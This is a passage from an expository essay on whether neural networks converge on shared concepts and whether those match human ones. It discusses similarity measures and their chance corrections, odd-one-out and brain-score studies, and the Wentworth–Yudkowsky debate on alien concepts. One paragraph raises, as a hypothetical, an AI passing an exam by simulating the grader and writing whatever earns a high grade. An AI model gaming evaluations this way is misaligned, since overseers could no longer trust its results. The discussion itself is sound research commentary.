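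Huh and colleagues also suggested a mechanism. The *pointwise mutual information* of two things x and y compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

If 1% of photographs contain a tulip, 2% contain a vase and 0.1% contain both, tulips and vases occur together five times as often as they would by chance, so their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Some networks learn by making the activations of things that occur together more alike and those of other things less alike. In an idealised network of this kind, with no limit on its size, the dot product of the activations for any two things would equal their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Two such networks in the same world would have the same table of dot products for all pairs of things.

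Bangachev and colleagues doubt that this explains much about real networks. Things that occur together in photographs need not occur together in text. Real networks also represent billions of items with at most a few thousand activations, so they could reproduce the table only if its structure were very simple, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it is. It is also unclear how the table relates to language models, which learn by predicting the next word.

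### How much of the likeness is chance

Two unrelated networks do not score zero. With n inputs, the chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), so ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs give about 0.01, however large the networks are. The chance level of CKA depends on the networks themselves. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give it as

√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

where D is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. Two unrelated networks with an effective dimension of 200 would have a CKA of about 0.2 on 1,024 inputs. If larger networks have more dimensions, their CKA can rise with size even when they have nothing in common.

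Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) say in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that depth also inflates the scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

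To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had a random one, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times to find a threshold, τ, that scores from unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time. They then rescaled each raw score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.375.

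Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images, the same kind of data Huh and colleagues used. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The more capable the language model, the more its neighbouring inputs matched those of the vision model, but the distances between inputs did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the narrower claim that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and named it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis after Plato's student.

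Shi and colleagues dispute the result for CKA. Gröger and colleagues search for the best pair of layers again in every shuffle, so the layers with the largest effective dimension set their threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. If the effective dimension grows faster with model size than the raw score does, the correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one. Shi and colleagues measured the trend in four families of language models as a rank correlation, which is 1 if every larger model scores higher and −1 if every larger model scores lower.

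| Family of language models | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. That seems fair, though they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend within either family to be statistically significant.

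Another of Shi and colleagues' results casts some doubt on the neighbour trend, which had survived the correction. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before they compared networks. Without clipping, the trends at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Clipping may well be the better choice, since a few huge activations can otherwise dominate every distance, but a trend that reverses without it is weak support for a general law.

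For natural abstractions, how much the networks agree matters more than whether their agreement is growing, and the agreement looks small. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap between vision and language models on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs. With ten nearest neighbours, the median overlap fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest. Koepke and colleagues had reported a similar drop on a million pairs earlier in 2026, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure.

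But a larger set also contains closer neighbours. Among 256 photographs, the nearest neighbours of a tulip may be other flowers. Among 16,384, they may all be red tulips in similar light, so the two models have to agree on much finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the set, the overlap stayed roughly the same. Agreement relative to chance is higher on the larger set. The overlap of 0.091 for 256 photographs is a little over twice the chance level, while the overlap of 0.0085 for 16,384 is about 14 times the chance level. These figures are consistent with models that share kinds such as "flower" but differ over the details within each kind.

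### Untrained networks and reasoning

Shuffling the pairs shows how similar two networks would seem if their inputs were unrelated, but not how similar they were before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared trained models with untrained ones, using 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models, whose weights were random.

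These are raw scores, so chance could account for some of the similarity. It can't account for all of it, because neighbour overlap, which has a chance level below 0.01 here, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar because they share a design, and that training makes them less similar. Even with random weights, a network probably turns similar texts into similar activations, and networks of similar design would do so in similar ways.

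This seriously weakens a high score between two language models as evidence that both have discovered the same facts about the world. Comparisons between vision and language models provide stronger evidence, because a photograph of a tulip and the word "tulip" have little in common that two random networks could both preserve. Running the same test on untrained vision and language models would help show how much stronger that evidence is.

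Usama and Chang also looked at which parts of the networks are similar. They split each model at the first layer where a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations, could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models process inputs similarly but reason differently. The figure before the split is about as high as the one for untrained models, so training may have made the models diverge mainly in their later layers. Those layers also prepare the output, and the models have different vocabularies, so some of the divergence may have little to do with reasoning.

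Usama and Chang found that networks were more alike on the problems that most models failed (CKA of 0.897) than on those that most models solved (0.830). If networks became alike by representing the world accurately, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. Mathematics did fit that expectation, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has so few correct methods that successful models must use similar ones, but they proposed this after seeing the result and acknowledge that it needs a separate test.

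They also tested whether models use this shared information. A probe trained to predict when one model would be right did so for another model with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions from a model's activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers, depending on which problems they included. The shared signal was so weak that removing it provides little evidence about concepts that models may represent more strongly, such as kinds of flower.

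### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To learn which difference matters, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, used a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they joined all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that the trees of two models had in common. All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would produce, and larger models generally shared more.

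You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour the more the two models disagreed about the distance involved. When a 10% mismatch removed about 60% of the credit, 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the global agreement remained. At a setting ten times stricter, less than 6% of either remained. A mismatch of only 1% removes almost two-thirds of the credit at that setting, so the distances could fail this test and still be fairly similar. But agreement also rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter, which supports their view that the relations converge more than the distances do.

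The tree captures less global structure than it appears to, because it must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that models shared. The other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but they could not establish that the matches increased with model size.

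Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why networks might agree on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They suppose that each thing has a small set of attributes and that a network represents it as a sum of directions, one for each attribute. A tulip might be the sum of "flower", "red" and "has a stem". The attributes are the same in every network, but each network has its own direction and weight for each attribute. Things that share many attributes are therefore close together in any good network, while the exact distances depend on that network's weights.

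To test this, they applied a *sparse autoencoder* to each of 30 sets of representations from image models, text models and models that handle both. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned list, which here had 16,384 entries. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original activations, most clearly when one model handled images and the other text. This is expected if networks share a stock of separate concepts, as Lang, Chan and Jenner's claim 1b requires. It is not conclusive, because a sparse autoencoder produces separate features even if the network doesn't use them. The models were also small by current standards, with at most four billion adjustable numbers.

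Agreement also depends on how much data the networks had about a thing. Bangachev and colleagues gave common English words to language models and to models that represent texts as lists of numbers, and measured how much the models' representations overlapped for 500 words at a time. The overlap fell as the words became rarer, almost linearly with 1/√f, where f is the frequency of the word. The error of a statistical estimate shrinks with more data in the same way, so a word a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the error. Networks probably agree less about "tulip" than about "flower", which is a much more common word.

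### Joining parts of different networks

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used both neighbour overlap and stitching to study world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. Each world model had a fixed vision network, which turned images into activations, and a predictor, which learned how those activations change after an action. The vision networks included DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, which use the transformer design common in current AI, and ResNet, which uses the older convolutional design. The world models learned five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze and moving a rope.

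Li and colleagues chose the predictor of one successful DINOv2 model as a reference. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors paired with SigLIP and MAE grew more similar to it on most tasks. Similarity between the vision networks does not fully explain this, because after one round the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks, and their similarity often increased only later. With longer training, it rose, fell or levelled off, depending on the model and the task.

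The predictor that worked with ResNet stayed far from the reference throughout. Li and colleagues attribute this to its different design, which would count against the claim that most minds converge. But the ResNet model was also among the worst at the tasks. For example, it pushed an object into place in 26% of attempts, compared with 90% for the reference model. It may have failed to converge partly because it had not learned the tasks well.

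For the stitching test, Li and colleagues joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, trained only small adapters, and used the result to plan actions. The six combinations reached the goal in 72% to 90% of attempts in the maze, and in 0% to 64% in a harder task with a wall. With DINOv2 in front and SigLIP behind, the combined model succeeded in 90% of maze attempts and 62% of wall attempts. The two original models succeeded in every maze attempt, and in 90% and 86% of wall attempts. Some of the combined models' success may come from what the adapters learned, but the adapters were small, so the translation cannot have needed much computation.

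In the wall task, the order of the models mattered. The combined model succeeded in 42% of attempts with DINOv2 in front and MAE behind, but in only 2% with the order reversed. Li and colleagues explain that the MAE model was weaker at this task, and that no adapter can supply information the front half lacks. The theorems are asymmetric in the same way.

Two networks can also score badly on similarity even when one is easy to translate into the other. Shi and colleagues show this with linear autoencoders, very simple networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. They trained the two networks in each pair separately by plain gradient descent, the standard method of reducing errors step by step. None of the 48 pairs met their standards for matching neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size they tried. Yet they prove that any two such networks that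 reconstruct the same data as well as possible differ only by an invertible linear map, so each activation in one is a fixed weighted sum of the activations in the other.

When Shi and colleagues added weight decay, a common training setting that keeps a network's numbers small, the pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples. More data without weight decay did not help. The problem may be milder in realistic networks. In a similar experiment with image classifiers trained on 250,000 images, the neighbours agreed in all 96 pairs even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

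### From a similarity score to a single concept

All these scores are averages over many inputs, so they are a poor guide to any one concept. If 10 of 1,024 test images show tulips, two networks could give those ten images completely different neighbours, and this would lower the average overlap by only about 0.01.

Conversely, two networks can have a low score even if they share the same concept of a tulip. Suppose that 100 of the images show tulips and that both networks place all the tulips together, well away from everything else. One network arranges them by colour and the other by background, and the two arrangements are unrelated. In both networks, each tulip's ten nearest neighbours are all tulips, but only about one in ten is the same image, so the overlap for tulips is about 0.1 even though the networks agree about which images show tulips.

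The score also depends on the choice of test images. If none of them shows a plastic tulip, the score does not measure whether the networks would treat one as a tulip. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this kind of difficulty with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when she sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog", in which case it misrepresents the horse, or "dog or badly lit horse", in which case it is always accurate. We cannot tell which it means from a list of the occasions when it occurs.

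A similarity score has the same limitation, because researchers compute it only from the activations that each input produces. Two networks might match perfectly because both represent tulips, or because both represent red, cup-shaped things on green stems. Landau and Keren suggest finding out what an activation does inside the network, including how later parts use it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. The score also doesn't help an engineer find the right activations, because rotating all of a network's activations moves every concept to a new direction but leaves CKA unchanged.

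## Whether machine concepts match human ones

Separately trained networks could share a concept of "tulip" that differs from the human one, so the premise that machine concepts match human ones needs its own evidence. That premise mixes together three questions: whether models have the concepts people have, whether they also have concepts people lack, and whether people can learn those. An engineer who only wants to find "tulip" in a model needs the model to have the human concept. To understand everything the model represents, she also has to be able to learn its unfamiliar concepts.

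Networks can converge on features that no person would recognise as concepts, so agreement among networks doesn't show that their concepts match human ones. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the correct label. When researchers built training images in which only these patterns were informative, networks of different designs trained on them still did well on ordinary test images.

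Networks may also learn similar concepts because they share designs, and because people took all the photographs and wrote nearly all the text they are trained on. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, found a clear trace of the training text inside language models. She translated the intermediate activations of Llama-3.1-70B into words while the model continued a French sentence about a boat. The nouns for water, lake and sun came out in English, although other parts of speech did not. Models with less varied training data used English in this way more often. Even so, the models' concepts may well be more general than any one language.

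### Odd-one-out judgments

The largest comparisons of human and machine concepts use a task in which a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The choice depends on all three objects. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common. The human data now consist of 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about 1,854 kinds of object, according to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025).

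To summarise the choices, researchers give each object a list of numbers, none below zero, which say how strongly it has each of a few dozen properties. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) gives the formula for the probability that people pick object k out of i, j and k:

P(k) = exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)]

Here x_i · x_j means multiplying the lists for i and j position by position and adding up the results. The more alike i and j are, the more likely people are to reject k. A computer adjusts the lists until they predict people's choices well. A penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero, which makes the properties easier to interpret.

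Suppose the only two properties are "plant" and "red". A tulip scores 1.5 on "plant" and 1 on "red", a sunflower 1.5 and 0, and a fire engine 0 and 1.5. The dot products are 2.25 for the tulip and the sunflower, 1.5 for the tulip and the fire engine, and 0 for the sunflower and the fire engine. People should reject the fire engine 63% of the time, the sunflower 30% and the tulip 7%.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked models the same kind of question and collected 4.7 million answers for *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. The models were ChatGPT-3.5, which used text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also use images, according to a summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). Du and colleagues described each model's choices with 66 properties. Many were easy to name, such as "animal-related", and the objects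 fell into clusters much like those in the human data. The model that could use images made choices more like people's, according to Xinhua (2025). Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

This is good evidence that the models sort ordinary objects roughly as people do. It is weaker evidence about what goes on inside them, because a model trained on human writing could give human answers by predicting what people tend to say. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a model's activations instead of asking it questions. They feed it three objects, find the two whose activations are most alike, and count the remaining object as the model's choice. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes this method. *Revealing emergent human-like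 conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a similar test on representations from language models, including LLaMA3-70B. The representations predicted people's choices, but less accurately than the maximum possible, which is about 68% because people disagree with one another. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Differences between tasks also limit how close a match to expect. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares two measures of how similar people find objects: ratings from people who read the objects' names, and distances computed from other people's choices among photographs. The two measures correlated at 0.73. A model that correlated with people at 0.7 would therefore be hard to tell apart, by this measure, from people doing a slightly different task.

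A concept should stay much the same when someone asks about it in another way. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports that people passed this test and models of the time failed it. A map of concepts built from the features that a model attributed to each thing captured 89% of the variation in people's similarity ratings, but a map built from the model's odd-one-out choices captured only 69%. The models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The test is still useful, because if a model's concept of a tulip changes with the question, there is no single match between it and the human concept.

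The odd-one-out task also tests very few fine distinctions. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so 4.7 million judgments cover less than 0.5% of them. If researchers spread the judgments evenly, each pair of objects, such as two similar flowers, would appear together only about eight times. Most questions involve objects that are easier to tell apart, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison. A model could answer nearly all of them as people do and still differ from people on a fine distinction, for example by classifying a plastic tulip as a tulip.

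### Comparisons with the brain

Brain scans let researchers compare human and machine representations without relying on anyone's answers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In 22 of them, researchers gave the same text, pictures or sounds to people and to a model, then found the weighted sum of the model's activations that best predicted the people's brain activity. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is the model's *brain score*.

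Several studies found that larger models had higher brain scores, and one found that the scores rose with the logarithm of model size. But larger models usually have more activations, which give the weighted sum more numbers to draw on. López-Cardona and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues checked whether this explained the higher scores by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions. The advantage of size shrank or reversed, and the part of the score that came from training may have fallen as models grew. Other studies did find that particular properties of language contributed to the scores, beyond simple word information and the ability to predict the next word.

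Training on more text does not steadily bring models closer to the brain either. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues interpret the 25 studies as evidence that brains and models converge on shared abstract structure, but the results on size seem too mixed to support a strong version of that idea.

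A high brain score is also limited evidence that a model's concepts match human ones. If the model's activations predict the brain's, the model contains the information that the brain uses, but it may also contain much more, and it may divide that information up differently. The same one-way relation holds between Bob's latent and Alice's. Du and colleagues matched their models with brain regions that respond especially to bodies, faces and scenes. These categories are so broad that a model could match those regions despite almost any disagreement with people about which flowers are tulips.

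### Relations between concepts

People know that a tulip is a flower, that a flower is part of a plant and that a plant is alive. A model could separate tulips from other things well and still lack these relations, which would matter as soon as it had to handle something new. Comparing whole similarity maps mostly doesn't measure these relations.

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) use a model's mistakes to test whether it relates concepts to each other as people do. They represent human knowledge of a subject as a graph that links specific concepts to more general ones, then calculate how much of the model's uncertainty the graph accounts for.

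For example, an image classifier gives a photograph a 50% chance of being a tulip, 25% of being a lily and 25% of being a hyacinth, which is 1.5 bits of uncertainty. If someone moves up the graph and asks only whether the photograph shows a flower, no uncertainty remains, so the human concept "flower" accounts for all of it. A second classifier gives 50% to a tulip, 25% to a red balloon and 25% to a wine glass. It is equally uncertain and equally likely to be right, but one bit of uncertainty remains about whether the object is a flower or manufactured. The human categories therefore account for only a third of its uncertainty, and its mistakes suggest that it relies on a red colour and a cup-like shape.

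Boggust and colleagues report that the method helped experts tell apart errors that had looked alike. It also led to improvements in the human graphs, so a mismatch does not always mean that the model is wrong. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that language models organise concepts in much the same way as WikiData, a public database of facts that people maintain. This shows that models can learn human relations between concepts from human text, but not that they would have found the same relations by studying the world themselves.

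### Concepts that people lack

AlphaZero is a better place to look for unfamiliar concepts. Google DeepMind's program learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. Any useful concepts it has that chess players lack can't have come from human writing.

Schut devised a way to extract such concepts and teach them to chess experts. The method finds a candidate concept in AlphaZero's activations, checks that the concept influences the program's behaviour, and screens out concepts that human players already have. Schut taught the remaining concepts through chess puzzles rather than definitions, and tested the method with grandmasters. She presents the study as an example of how people can learn from machines as well as inspect them.

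Chess allows an unusually clear test because the program can evaluate whether a move is good. But grandmasters could do better on puzzles after practice because they have grasped the concept, because they have learned to expect surprising moves, or because they have warmed up. Even if they have grasped it, a concept about a 64-square board may not be a good guide to what a language model with billions of parameters represents.

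Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, doubts that existing words can describe language models' concepts, and proposes inventing new words. He and three colleagues add an invented word to a language model and train only the list of numbers that represents it, until requests that use the word produce texts like those in a set of examples. They then ask the model in plain English what the word means. To check its answer, they replace the invented word with the explanation and see whether the model behaves the same way.

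In an early experiment, the examples for the new word were very terse, single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of the word, it included "lack". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and requested "a lack answer", it replied with a few clipped words and ingredients. An explicit request for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone. A different model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, also gave a shorter answer than usual when asked for "a lack answer". Hewitt calls "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a description that works for models but seems odd to people.

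This is modest evidence that a model can give a familiar word a meaning that people don't give it. An engineer who reads the word "tulip" in a model's description of itself may be wrong to assume she knows what it covers. But a person who has seen the tiramisu recipe understands fairly quickly what "a lack answer" is. Hewitt tested the descriptions only on models, so we don't know how well people could learn and use a large vocabulary of this kind. Wentworth expects that they could learn most of it, except where an AI runs on so much hardware that some of its concepts would not fit in a human brain.

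### Senses and purposes

Critics of natural abstractions argue that two minds share concepts mainly because the minds are alike. If two observers study the same garden, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white camera, the second will never form the concept "blue", however long it looks. Different purposes could also lead to different concepts. Suppose that two programs with the same senses play a game on the same board of 36 black and white squares, and that neither has enough memory to treat every square separately. The first earns points for black squares in the top half of the board and white ones in the bottom half, so it will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The second earns points for a black centre and a white rim, so it will probably form "centre" and "rim" instead.

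The critics add that if the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, limits, surroundings and purposes, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

Wentworth replied that narrow or weak agents do use different concepts, but draw them from the same set. Agents with more similar senses and goals use more similar subsets. An agent capable enough to pursue many goals will need nearly the whole set. It could in principle use fewer concepts, but would then need enormously more computation or data. In the board game, the two programs would also need each other's concepts if they played on the same board, because each would have to predict the other's moves.

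The reply is convincing about agents that must deal with one another, but less convincing about how much agents will have in common when they don't have to. Honeybees tell one another where food is by dancing, and biologists needed years of study to understand the dances. People could learn the bees' concepts, but nothing in ordinary human life forced them to. Similarly, an AI that has no reason to care about gardens may never learn the concept "tulip", even if it is able to.

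The redundancy condition helps identify which concepts depend on a particular sense. If many kinds of evidence reveal a concept, an observer should still be able to learn it when any one of them is missing. Only colour reveals "blue", so an observer without colour vision cannot learn it. A tulip has a shape, a texture, a scent and a season as well as a colour, so a blind person can learn the concept by touch, and an observer with a black-and-white camera can learn it from the outline of the petals.

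Language models are an odd test of this objection, because they have no senses but learn from text written by people who do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-3 rated musical notes as less similar the further apart they were, except that similarity rose again at the octave, as it does in people's ratings. GPT-4's judgments about colours also reproduced patterns found in human ones. Text evidently contains much of what people know through their senses, though less about touch and especially movement. We cannot infer from these results which concepts a mind would form without human senses or human descriptions.

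### Choices in physics

Some critics dispute that concepts are independent of the observer even where they most clearly seem to be, as in the physics of a gas in a box. To compute Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy for a gas, a physicist divides the continuous range of possible molecular arrangements into cells and counts the cells that fit the gas's overall state. Physics does not fix the size of the cells, and a different size gives a different entropy. Temperature also has no single physical basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but light, which has no molecules, can also have a temperature.

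A defender can accept all this but reply that Wentworth's example rests on energy, volume and the number of molecules, none of which depends on the size of the cells. Temperature's several physical bases also matter little for translation, because a natural latent only has to summarise the information one part of a system carries about another. The critics are right that an observer must still choose which systems to study, at what scale and for how long, since temperature would be of little use to someone who could track every molecule for a billionth of a second.

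Newton's concept of mass and Einstein's give nearly the same numbers for objects moving much slower than light, but different numbers for objects moving close to its speed. Similarly, a human concept and its counterpart in an AI might agree in ordinary situations but diverge in situations nobody has yet encountered.

The critics also offer a simpler explanation for the agreement found so far. Current models may agree only because they all learn from photographs, text and measurements that people chose to make, at the scale of human life. This mostly helps someone who wants to read a present-day model, because learning from the same data as people makes it more likely to have human concepts. A future AI that learns mainly from its own instruments and experiments may be less likely to have them.

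### Confused models and alien ones

A model's concepts may become more human and then less so as it improves. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has sketched a curve of how easy models might be to understand as they become more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. The concepts become clear near human ability and increasingly alien beyond it.

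There is some evidence for the confused stage. Older image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape, and researchers found a single unit in one network that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) cites work in which networks trained on more data made errors somewhat more like people's but did not necessarily match brain recordings better. The alien stage is harder to study because it involves concepts that people would struggle to recognise.

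Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long expected powerful AI to think in alien concepts. In 2022 he wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from human ones and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth quotes this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* and guesses that disagreement on this point explains most of the difference between their views. He gives Yudkowsky's position a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

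Yudkowsky gave a milder answer in the comments. He would not be surprised to find separate thoughts about electrons in an AI, because that concept is used purely to predict the natural world. He expects a worse match for concepts that concern possible actions, and the worst for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. He counts human values among these and gives "easy to understand" as an example. An AI that never experiences effort might have no such category, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He allowed, though, that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI.

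Wentworth illustrated the alien case with an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic entities of modern particle physics. Its simulation contains people and tulips, but it never uses the concept of a person or a tulip. One reader objected that an AI this capable could surely learn human concepts if it had to answer questions about them. Wentworth replied that it would not need to, because it could pass an exam by simulating the grader and writing whatever marks on the page would lead to a high grade. He added that he was playing devil's advocate and did not expect real AIs to work like this.

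The theorems on natural latents apply even to this AI. Its simulation of a garden accounts for every link between blossoms and leaves, so it determines which plants are tulips. But nothing in the simulation corresponds to "tulip", and an engineer who wanted the concept would have to build it from the simulated fields herself. The example also shows that a model's humanlike answers are weak evidence that it has human concepts, which is a problem for any study that relies on a model's choices.

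Another reader argued that the difference would become dangerous when no person is there to react. While a person is present, the AI can predict her reactions perfectly, so its answers stay correct. Without her, its idea of what she would accept depends on whatever concepts it happened to learn. For example, an AI trained to name flowers might have learned to predict the sounds a florist makes, and after she goes home those sounds are no longer related to the flowers. A third reader doubted this, because an AI that had learned to extract people's opinions from its simulation in a huge variety of cases would have had plenty of practice at the step that is supposed to fail.

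Nobody could build the quantum-field AI, because it would need far too much computation, and limits on computation are one of the main reasons to expect a model to use summaries. A milder problem remains. Wentworth notes that even on the pessimistic view, the likely difficulty is that a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's terms would be very long, so people would have to specify it very precisely. There is also a limit to how much a useful AI's concepts can differ from ours. Another commenter observed that an AI that could not understand human concepts at all could not read human science either, and would have to discover electrons for itself.

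The experiments described so far can't settle which of the two men is right, because they mostly concern animals, tools, food and other objects, where both expect a fair amount of overlap between human and machine concepts. A better test would compare people and models on concepts such as "easy to understand" or "appealing". It would use the models' activations, since a model can easily learn how people use these words without sharing the concepts.

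### Hard cases for the tulip

Even for a concept like "tulip", a machine's concept can match the human one only as precisely as the human one is defined. People may agree about all the facts of a case and still disagree about whether the word applies.

| Case | What people agree on | What they may disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| A plastic tulip | It was never alive and will not grow | Whether it is a kind of tulip or only an imitation |
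| A tulip bulb in winter | It should produce a tulip in spring | Whether it is a tulip already |
| A cross between two species of tulip | It is a tulip | Which species it belongs to, or whether it is a new one |
| A painting of a tulip | Nobody needs to water it | Whether "that is a tulip" is true or just shorthand |

A plastic tulip passes a test based on its blossom and leaves, but fails tests based on scent, growth or microscopic structure. A model trained only on photographs has no information about those last three properties, so it could treat plastic and living tulips alike without making an error on its data. People use both a category that includes plastic tulips and one that doesn't, depending on whether they are decorating a room or planting a garden.

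A tulip bulb lacks the blossom and leaves that identified the tulip in summer, and to an untrained eye it looks rather like an onion. A concept that covers the bulb therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as its cells or what it becomes in April. A model trained on videos of whole seasons would have a reason to connect the bulb with the flower, but one trained on single photographs would have a reason only if captions linked the two.

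Lang, Chan and Jenner's claim 1b requires natural concepts to be discrete, and hybrids are one way to test this. "Tulip" passes easily, since gardeners do not find plants halfway between tulips and sunflowers. The boundaries between tulip species are less sharp where the species interbreed. An AI could agree with people about which plants are tulips but divide them into species differently, and botanists might be unable to say which division was right.

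Human labels may mislead a model about painted tulips. The person who labels the training images knows a painted tulip from a real one, but if they write "tulip" under both photographs and paintings, the model does best with a concept like "looks like a tulip".

When people disagree about how to apply a concept, a model that matches their answers more often does not always have a more human concept. Suppose 60% of people would call a plastic tulip a tulip. A model that always says yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that says yes 60% of the time, as often as people do, agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed in a similar way about marriage. One listed it as a concept that does not depend on the mind using it. Another pointed out that after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say two people were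 never married, while the second reader himself would say they were.

When people disagree about what a word covers, checking whether a model can make the distinctions they make is more useful than checking whether it uses the word as they do. Two people may disagree about whether a plastic tulip is a tulip, but both can tell it from a living one. A model that represents "living tulip" and "tulip-shaped object" separately can accommodate either person's usage, but an engineer who wants to find "tulip" inside the model must first decide which of these concepts she means.

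## Finding the concept of a tulip inside a trained model

An engineer who has decided that she means "living tulip" still has to find that concept among thousands of unlabelled activations. She can train a probe on labelled examples to tell tulips from other things. Or she can train a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, and look through the features it produces for one that represents tulips. She can then change what she finds and see how the model's behaviour changes.

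### Training a probe

For a probe, the engineer might collect a thousand sentences, half of them about tulips, and run the model on each one. She records the activations x at one layer, usually at the last word, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. A computer then chooses a list of weights w, one for each activation, and a constant b, so that the formula

P(tulip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

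gives a high probability for the tulip sentences and a low one for the rest. The list w is a direction in the space of activations, and the formula can score any new sentence. Researchers often grade a probe by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random tulip sentence above a random sentence about something else. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

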